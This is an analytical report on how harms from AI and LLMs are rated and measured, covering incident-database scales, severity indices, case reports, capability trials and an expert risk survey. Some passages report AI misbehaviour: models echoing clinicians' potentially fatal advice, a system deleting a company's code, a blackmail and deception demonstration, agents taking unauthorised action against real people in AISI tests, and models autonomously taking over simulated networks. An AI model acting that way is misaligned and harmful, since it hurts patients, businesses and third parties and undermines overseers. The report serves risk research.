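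A rating depends on its anchors, the descriptions of what each level means. In an older CSET scale on the AI Incident Database, "moderate" bodily harm means that people were injured but not killed, "severe" means that a small number were gravely injured or killed, and "critical" requires at least the deaths of many people. For financial harm, "negligible" means a minor expense that is easy to remedy, "moderate" means that the incident materially affected someone's financial interests, and "severe" means that it significantly disrupted financial interests across a region or country. From "minor" upwards, near misses count at the same level as actual harm.

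These anchors combine scope and severity, which Bostrom's grid separates. The step from "severe" to "critical" depends on how many people die, while the step from "moderate" to "severe" injury depends on how badly each person is hurt. Reversibility appears only in the lowest level, in the words "easily remedied".

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Someone grading this incident on the older scale would check first for bodily harm, then for loss of money or property, which a cruel message alone does not cause. If the student was not physically harmed, the grade would be "negligible", or "moderate" if the grader believed the student was nearly injured. The grade therefore depends on a guess about how close the student came to self-harm. On the current tracker, the message would also receive separate ratings for malicious content and psychological harm.

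The exact numbers used to anchor severity levels are partly a matter of convention. A later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a five-level scale that drew on the CSET framework and Mylius's work. It first set catastrophic financial harm at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because people who tried out the survey thought $10 billion was too low compared with the other levels.

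The ratings are also uncertain. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on the five-level scale. He found more disagreement in the qualitative categories than in the numerical ones. The project's pages now differ on how far the ratings have been checked. According to the page on the harm scale, an article still to be published shows that the LLM agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a systematic validation study as not yet complete.

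Mylius also does not claim that a level means the same in every category. A 3 is the middle of both the privacy scale and the physical harm scale, but that is no reason to think the two harms are equally bad.

### Counts by domain and severity

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of 10 June 2026. The table compares its incident counts for each domain with that domain's share of entries in the AI Risk Repository, the merged catalogue described earlier.

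| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of risks in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% | 16% |
| System safety and failures | 314 | 21% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | 14% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 5% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% | 19% |

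Malicious use and misinformation make up a much larger share of the incident record than of the literature. The largest gap in the other direction is for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which accounts for almost a fifth of the catalogued risks but only 24 incidents. Writers may worry too much about lost jobs and concentrated power, or such harms may rarely occur as events that a newspaper can report. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the second must account for part of the gap, because the tracker rates individual incidents and its developers state that it does not capture harms such as the displacement of workers.

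None of these figures is specific to LLMs. The 1,498 cases cover AI, algorithms and automated systems of every kind, including a 2018 incident that harmed warehouse workers and another that harmed an aeroplane's passengers and crew. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on its trends page that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of such failures may still have grown, because a surge in fraud would reduce their share. Mylius told TIME that grouping chatbots with autonomous vehicles makes it very difficult to identify trends.

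Most of the severity ratings are low. For direct financial harm, the LLM gave 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78 per cent) a rating of 1, meaning negligible, and only 10 a rating of 5, meaning catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, such as an insult that cost nobody any money. The high share of 1s therefore mostly reflects how many incidents were about something else, and does not show that AI fraud usually costs its victims little.

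Similarly, the aeroplane incident received a 4 for direct physical harm but a 1 for malicious content, so averaging its ratings over all the categories would make a serious accident look mild.

### Two attempts to combine frequency and severity

A count of incidents treats them all alike, while a list of the worst cases doesn't show how often they happen. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, AIH, that tries to combine frequency and severity using only the order of the severity levels. Precise severity scores would be hard to justify, since even curators of the AIID often disagree on how severe the same incident was. For each category of harm, AIH is the area under a curve showing the share of incidents at or below each severity level. It rises as more incidents move towards the top of the scale.

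Vei and colleagues applied the AIH measure to the AIAAIC Repository, found that political and physical harms ranked highest, and concluded that both needed urgent attention. When Giudici and colleagues later applied it to the MIT tracker, malicious content ranked first of ten categories for direct harm, while democracy ranked sixth and physical harm seventh. The two studies used different databases, categories and raters, so neither refutes the other. But a government that used AIH to set priorities would get results that depended heavily on which database it used.

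AIH also relies on numbers more than its purpose suggests. With straight lines between the points on the curve, the area for ratings from 0 to 5 is simply

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6.

An average treats all steps between severity levels as equal, so one incident that rises from negligible to catastrophic changes AIH exactly as much as four incidents that each rise from level 1 to level 2. Vei and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an older measure that averages ranks. The method doesn't require an estimate of how much worse a catastrophe is than a minor harm, but its formula still implies a very low one.

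Giudici and colleagues then added an index that combines three kinds of severity rating. Direct ratings cover harm that the incident caused immediately, indirect ratings cover secondary harm, and inferred ratings cover harm that the rater deduced from the description. For each category, they counted the incidents at each of the five positive levels on each of these three pathways. Their relative distance-Gini index measures how unequal the five levels are:

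R = 1/(2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ ((aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)/āₛ)² )

Here n is the number of levels (five), d the number of pathways (three), aᵢₛ the number of incidents at level i on pathway s, and āₛ the average number per level on that pathway. R is zero if the incidents are spread evenly over the levels and reaches 4√3/15, or about 0.462, if they all fall into a single level.

| Category | AIH, direct harm | Average rating this implies | R |
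|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

On this index, environmental harm ranks first of the ten categories and malicious content last, almost the reverse of their order on AIH. Environmental harm ranks first because nearly every incident has the same environmental rating, negligible. In an earlier version of the tracker, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* listed only one incident with a direct environmental score above negligible. R would be just as high if every incident had been an environmental catastrophe, because swapping the severity levels doesn't change the result.

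Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean that a category is more severe, prevalent or important. But they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities. Environmental harm may well deserve that attention, since data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, but a table with almost no recorded environmental harm is not evidence that it does.

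### Cases from different parts of the grid

Individual case reports keep details that an index leaves out, including doubts about the cause. Some of the most serious cases involve people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news outlets reported several such cases between 2024 and 2026, and the conversations often ran to thousands of messages. The harm to the person who died is personal in scope, crushing and irreversible.

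News reports describe the deaths and the preceding conversations, but the chatbot's role is harder to establish. Plaintiffs in wrongful-death lawsuits allege that the systems lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. In January 2026, CNN Business reported that the chatbot company Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers' mental health. Such a settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding what caused the harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide may already be in danger, so a death after such a conversation is weak evidence of cause on its own. A transcript in which the chatbot encourages the person is much stronger evidence, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

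Harmful chatbots produced in large numbers are at the other end of the scope axis. One AIID entry concerns an assessment of chatbot personas, invented characters that users can talk to, on several platforms. The assessors judged that some promoted harms including suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues had an LLM estimate how many separate instances of harm each AIID entry described. The estimates for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from the persona entry and one other, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. This report classes the personas as a hazard because the assessment documents that they exist, but not how many people they hurt, if any.

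Fraud is easier to document because victims can count their losses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million scam that used general-purpose AI, a category broader than LLMs. Such a loss could ruin a small firm, but reaching the survey's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe would take nearly 4,000 scams of that size.

The same paper lists a general-purpose AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Causation is much less doubtful here than in the suicide cases, because the system did the damage itself, without any later human decision. The scope is local at most, since the damage falls on one company and perhaps its customers. Whether it is endurable depends largely on backups, because a company without a recent copy may lose years of work instead of an afternoon.

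Another entry on the list concerns people who used AI to help plan attacks with explosives. Such an attack is local in scope and crushing in severity for anyone it kills. Evidence that the planners used AI doesn't show that AI made the attack possible. The attack would probably have gone ahead anyway if the chatbot only repeated what a search engine would have found. If it corrected a mistake that would have made the device fail, its help was decisive, and removing the chatbot might have saved lives. An incident database can file both cases under the same heading.

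The paper presents these events alongside a demonstration that AI systems are capable of blackmail and deception. A demonstration can reveal a hazard, but it is not a harm, so including it with these events would inflate any count of people hurt.

### From incidents to rates

A rising count of incidents does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such counts mix three quantities, which one can write as a product:

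recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × chance that a harm enters the record.

If twice as many people use chatbots, the number of recorded incidents can double even though each conversation is as safe as before. It can also double because journalists have become more interested in the subject. If a company makes its chatbot safer but the number of users grows fast enough, the total harm still goes up.

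The last factor varies greatly from one kind of harm to another. Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. A teenager's death after thousands of messages is more likely to make the news than a wrong dose corrected by a pharmacist. Company filings don't fill the gap. Among 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with the filings of the companies involved to the US securities regulator, the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent. Companies disclose some incidents elsewhere, as Anthropic did in its November 2025 report on what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. But attackers don't publicise their attacks, and failed attacks usually go unreported. For this reason Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether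 harm from AI cyberattacks was growing relative to exposure.

One attempt to estimate self-harm risks from chatbots started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It used data on web traffic and user numbers to scale this to all American chatbot users, then applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models reply badly.

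| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the chance of a bad response fell by almost half while the number of bad responses rose by two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they give that label a weight of only 59 per cent, with 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

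The totals rest on bold assumptions. They use ChatGPT as a proxy for every other chatbot, including companion characters popular with teenagers. OpenAI measured its models' failure rates on "challenging" conversations, so applying those rates to all conversations about suicide probably overstates the number of bad replies. Each bad reply also counts as a harm, though most presumably do not lead to an injury. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the totals, because an error that stays constant largely cancels out in year-to-year comparisons.

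Even if the estimated totals were ten times too high, they would still be far larger than the number of cases in the databases. The AIID search for 2024 found two cases, both suicides, compared with an estimated 2.4 million bad replies. Deaths are the most severe harm, and journalists found some of them. The databases contain almost none of the bad replies that only left someone a little more hopeless.

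### Harms that leave no incident

The biased screening of job applicants described earlier would probably never enter a database, because applicants who lose an interview don't know why. If a journalist uncovered the bias by testing the software, the AIID would gain one entry. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for harms that are too private or diffuse for incident reports, and for harms common enough to show up in the general population, such as sexual deepfakes.

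Company filings have a similar gap. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings had mentioned the type of risk behind each of the 1,901 incidents. The filings had done so for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In one incident in the second group, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The incident did not involve a chatbot, but it shows how a company's account of its own risks can omit a harm to a whole society. US law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a weaker Turkish press may not cost Google's owner any money.

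Some catastrophes are missing from the databases because they have not happened. The databases contain no pandemic started with an LLM's help, which is some evidence that such pandemics are not frequent. The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have been watching. If such pandemics occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of none in four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, is e^(−4λ). This is above 5 per cent for any λ below about 0.75, so four years without one cannot rule out even a rate of one every 16 months. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the reasons come from biology and from what pandemics require, and the incident record adds very little.

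The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because the models and the number of people using them have changed greatly over those four years. Near misses could provide earlier warning, but only if someone notices how close they came to causing harm. Both CSET's framework and the OECD monitor allow for harm that has not yet occurred. No incident record will ever include an event in the corner of Bostrom's grid marked X, because no one would be left to record it.

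## What experiments and capability tests show

Incident records only include events that have already happened, but researchers can stage events in tests. They can give a model a fictional hospital case or point it at a mock company network, and count how often it does something dangerous. This makes tests especially useful for harms that are too rare, too new or too slight for anyone to report. Tests identify hazards, but estimating the risk requires further facts, most of which come from outside the laboratory.

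### From capability to harm

For a model to contribute to a deliberate attack, it must be capable of helping, someone must attempt the attack, the attempt must succeed in the real world, and the success must hurt people. In numbers,

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success.

The model's capability mainly affects the middle term. Suppose making a pathogen includes one hard laboratory step, and in a trial 5 per cent of novices complete it with the internet alone and 10 per cent with an LLM. These figures and those in the table are invented.

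| Link, with the LLM available | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 5 |
| Chance of passing the tested step | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of passing all the other steps | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 500,000 |

The test result is the same in both columns, and in both the LLM doubles expected deaths a year if it changes nothing else. That adds 0.0005 expected deaths a year in one column and 250,000 in the other. The trial measured only the second row, so it can't narrow that gap.

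The LLM may also change several factors at once. If it makes an attack look feasible, more people may try. If it doubles the number of attempts, the chance of passing the tested step, and the combined chance of passing all the others, the risk rises eightfold, but the trial measures only the doubling at the tested step.

Accidental harms follow a similar sequence, but the steps are easier to measure. For the overdose described earlier, an "attempt" is an ordinary question about a dose. A company can count such questions, and researchers can check how many wrong doses pharmacists catch.

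### Dangerous advice about one patient

Doctors who use an LLM for a second opinion may tell it what they already think. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models then repeat a doctor's dangerous mistakes. The researchers took 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a medical student wrote three to six "next steps" that an inexperienced doctor who had missed the diagnosis might propose, and an experienced clinician reviewed the steps.

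Clinicians then graded how badly each step could hurt the patient, using a scale from the World Health Organization (WHO). "Mild" harm needs little or no treatment. "Moderate" harm needs more treatment, lengthens a hospital stay or leaves a lasting loss of function. "Severe" harm needs a life-saving or other major intervention, shortens life or causes major permanent damage. "Death" means the incident caused or hastened the death. Two clinicians independently graded 114 of the steps and agreed on 78 per cent of them. Where they disagreed, the higher grade stood. After the researchers dropped 13 harmless steps, 246 remained.

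The researchers ran every case 20 times on 21 configurations of eight models. Each configuration pairs a model with a setting for how much it reasons before replying. They told each model to do its own analysis rather than mimic the doctor. The table shows averages across the 21 configurations, with the numbers of steps calculated from the study's percentages.

| Possible harm | Steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half the runs |
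|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models repeated potentially fatal advice least often, but still repeated almost a third of it at least once. GPT-4o, an older model, repeated 77.8 per cent of the potentially fatal steps, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1 per cent. There were only 27 such steps, so each one changes a model's score by nearly four percentage points.

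When Lopez and colleagues warned three models that the doctor was inexperienced or unsure, the models repeated mild and moderate errors far less often. But GPT-5 in its non-reasoning mode repeated 40.7 per cent of potentially fatal steps at least once without a warning, and between 37.0 and 51.9 per cent with one, depending on the wording. A count that ignored severity would have shown a clear improvement, even though the most serious errors had hardly changed.

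A filter that kept only the steps a model proposed in most of its runs worked better. It produced the lower figures in the last column and retained 73.1 per cent of the helpful steps that expert doctors had suggested.

Lopez and colleagues did not measure patient harm or what doctors do after a model agrees with them. The mistakes were invented, so they do not show how often real doctors make similar ones. The doctor had already proposed the harmful step, so the model mostly failed to catch an error rather than introducing one. In the two Gemini 3 Pro configurations, average overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most about half a percentage point after the model saw the doctor's notes, so it might have proposed many of those steps anyway.

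### Small changes of opinion in many people

Persuasion is at the other end of the scope axis, since a chatbot may move each person's opinion only slightly but can talk to millions of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

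| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate.

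In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

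A lasting shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale belongs in Bostrom's "imperceptible" column. It could still matter if a campaign's chatbot reached ten million voters before a close election, but the study doesn't show how many votes would change, since a person who moves from 20 to 22 still opposes the proposal. A change of opinion is also not harmful in itself, as the donations to Save the Children illustrate. It becomes harmful when, for example, a campaign uses false claims to turn people against a vaccine.

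Reaching voters is also harder than the experiments might suggest. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long talking to a stranger's chatbot. But many people now talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect, and the total harm depends heavily on whether they do.

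### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers test people on parts of the work that might precede a pandemic, because they cannot run an experiment on a pandemic itself. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading LLMs of the time, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

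Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). But people with LLMs got further through the intermediate steps, and 68.8 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. That last difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial could have missed a real effect of LLMs. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that an LLM multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented example above, this range would replace the doubling, but every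 other row would still be a guess.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants started with a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

Results are quite different for work done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biological tasks as novices with only the internet. That figure should not be used directly to calculate pandemic risk, because a plan for making a virus is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out. It does show that LLMs have changed the computer-based steps of the process most.

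Developers now run smaller trials of their own before releasing a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, with help from either its own model, Beam, or another company's model, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, and cites the small sample and an outlier among the results. Both are reasons to doubt any finding, including this reassuring one. Comparing two models also can't establish how much either one helps beyond what the internet already provides.

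### Attacks on simulated networks

In cybersecurity, testers can have a model carry out an entire attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Its easiest recent one, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps.

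A newer version of the same model doubled that score within weeks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The run counts for Zero Energy are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

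| Reported | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
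| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, so the cost would deter few attackers. But the test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Models in The Last Ones also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

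These ranges measure control over computers, not the damage to infrastructure that could follow. Zero Energy imitates a commercial research company, so an intruder there would steal secrets rather than cut off anyone's electricity. Cooling Tower is closer to a test of infrastructure damage because it includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. But none of the scores in the table above measures how many people would lose power or medical care, or for how long.

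### Severity labels in safety datasets

The laboratory trial and the cyber ranges count completed tasks, and only the clinical study grades what could follow from each failure. Developers need such grades as well, because a model or filter that learns from examples of harmful text should treat instructions for a weapon differently from an insult. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, published an early large dataset with severity labels, consisting of 265,000 pairs of questions and answers. People and AI systems together labelled the pairs under 19 categories of harm and three levels:

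- minor: a slight, short-term effect on individuals, who recover without outside help;
- moderate: possibly severe harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, which calls for professionals or the government to step in;
- severe: widespread, serious and long-lasting harm, often to groups, from which recovery takes national or international resources.

Each level combines how many people are hurt, how badly, and what it takes to recover. This gives odd results for the cases described earlier. The fatal overdose is only moderate because it harms one person, although the WHO scale puts it at the top. The biased screening is probably moderate too, because it does limited harm to a group. The pandemic is severe, the highest level, which also covers every other catastrophe from a regional disaster to extinction.

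Ji and colleagues used the labels to train a filter that recognises how harmful an answer is. It graded 85 per cent of answers correctly overall, but identified only 64 per cent of those that annotators had labelled severe. The overall figure was higher because the filter recognised moderate answers more easily. The dataset does not show how often people encounter each level of harm, because the researchers deliberately had a model write questions for all three levels.

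Lopez and colleagues published a newer and much smaller dataset of 246 graded recommendations in 2026. Its labels come from an established medical scale from the WHO, and a clinician gave a short reason for each. Because every item concerns one patient, the number of victims cannot affect the grade. But the scale still mixes severity with reversibility, since a lasting loss of function and a longer stay in hospital can both count as moderate. It also cannot grade the screening or a harm to a whole country, which the cruder 2024 labels can at least classify.

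### Do tests overstate or understate the danger?

Companies rely partly on capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a danger level, so it matters whether the tests overstate or understate the danger. Critics argue that they overstate it, because a real attacker also has to get past the model's safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid the people who guard it. An official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

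A trial with human attackers supports the critics. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people of varying skill a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. In most cases, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a full attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical training.

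The opposite complaint is that tests understate the danger, because models keep improving and testers get less out of them than a determined attacker would. When AISI measures progress over time, it allows each model only a small amount of computation per task, which it acknowledges lowers the scores. The participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in how to use an LLM, and 40 per cent of those with access never gave it a picture of their work. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range took five months to design and build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

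Both complaints can be right, because testers may underestimate what a model can do while their readers overestimate how often an attack would work. AISI's "floor" applies to capability, so the success rate against a company with alert defenders could still be well below 12 out of 12.

The weight of the critics' argument depends on what the model cannot do. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and do the physical work, and a better chatbot helps only partly with that, so a high score on a written test is weak evidence about casualties. In cybersecurity, the whole attack can run on computers. Most of the people in the hacking trial failed with an AI assistant, yet within a year GPT-6 Astra took over a better-protected network with no person involved. The two tests used different models, tasks and safeguards, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that limited human skill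 was part of what held the earlier attackers back. Some risks do not require an attacker. AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test in July 2026.

Reassuring results also go out of date faster than alarming ones. One model taking over a network is enough to show that models can do so, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's performance. The biology trial may also be dated because it used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Repeating the trial with current models and well-trained users would be far more informative than further argument about the old figures. Reflection reports that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

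## What surveys of experts and the public show

Most rows of the invented pandemic calculation were guesses, because no trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die in it. Researchers can still ask experts for their guesses and see how far they agree. A June 2026 survey did this for 24 risks from AI, and for 18 of them the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more. That result depends heavily on what the experts counted as a catastrophe.

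### How the Delphi study worked

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each specialist had worked on AI risk or governance for at least two years, or had made at least three substantial contributions to research or policy on it. More of them worked at universities than at any other kind of organisation, and only nine came from leading AI companies.

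In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and stay anonymous to one another. This one had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers showed the experts charts of the group's answers and their colleagues' written reasons, and the experts could then change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest, and reading other people's reasons clears up disagreements caused only by a misread definition. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

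The 24 risks are the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, so they cover all kinds of AI, not only LLMs. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the *severity likelihood heatmap* from MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, they were asked how likely each level of harm was to occur from that risk between 2025 and 2030. Spreading points let experts show doubt that a single grade would have hidden. For example, an expert who felt sure of serious harm but doubted the worst could put 25 points on "substantial", 70 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic".

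The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have pictured quite different policies.

### What the five levels meant

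The anchors covered ten areas of harm. Four of them show how the scale works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
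| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

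The fatal overdose is "substantial" on this scale, the same level as systematic voter suppression. A pandemic that kills two million people and one that kills everybody are both catastrophic, so the scale has no separate level for existential risk, the corner Bostrom marks X. Only the anchors for environmental damage explicitly mention reversibility, although "lock-in" implies that a harm lasts.

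The scale drew on tools for grading single incidents. A risk's total effect worldwide over five years is almost never negligible, though the effect of a single incident easily can be. One expert remarked that a lawyer who files a brief with citations invented by AI could cost someone $10,000 in a single case, which is already the limit of the bottom level. Another would not put any points on "minor" for a risk that had, in that expert's view, contributed to a suicide. For many of the 24 risks, experts were in effect choosing among the top three levels, which brings the averages closer together.

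None of the ten areas covers harm to AI systems themselves. The researchers told experts rating AI welfare to adapt the human rights column, found that they struggled to, and left the risk out of their charts. A five-level scale cannot record the view of one expert, who thought that the risk almost certainly amounts to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the total might be many times all the suffering in factory farming.

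### An order that depends on the measure

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks the risks by their average severity level. In the paper's example, a risk gets 20 per cent on negligible (1), 30 on minor (2), 30 on substantial (3), 15 on severe (4) and 5 on catastrophic (5). Multiplying each level's number by its share and adding the results gives an average of 2.55.

The table lists the five risks with the highest averages under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that can cause mass harm, for instance through deception, hacking or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends it. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others.

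| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | The same chance with mitigations | Average level if no catastrophe occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 3.19 |
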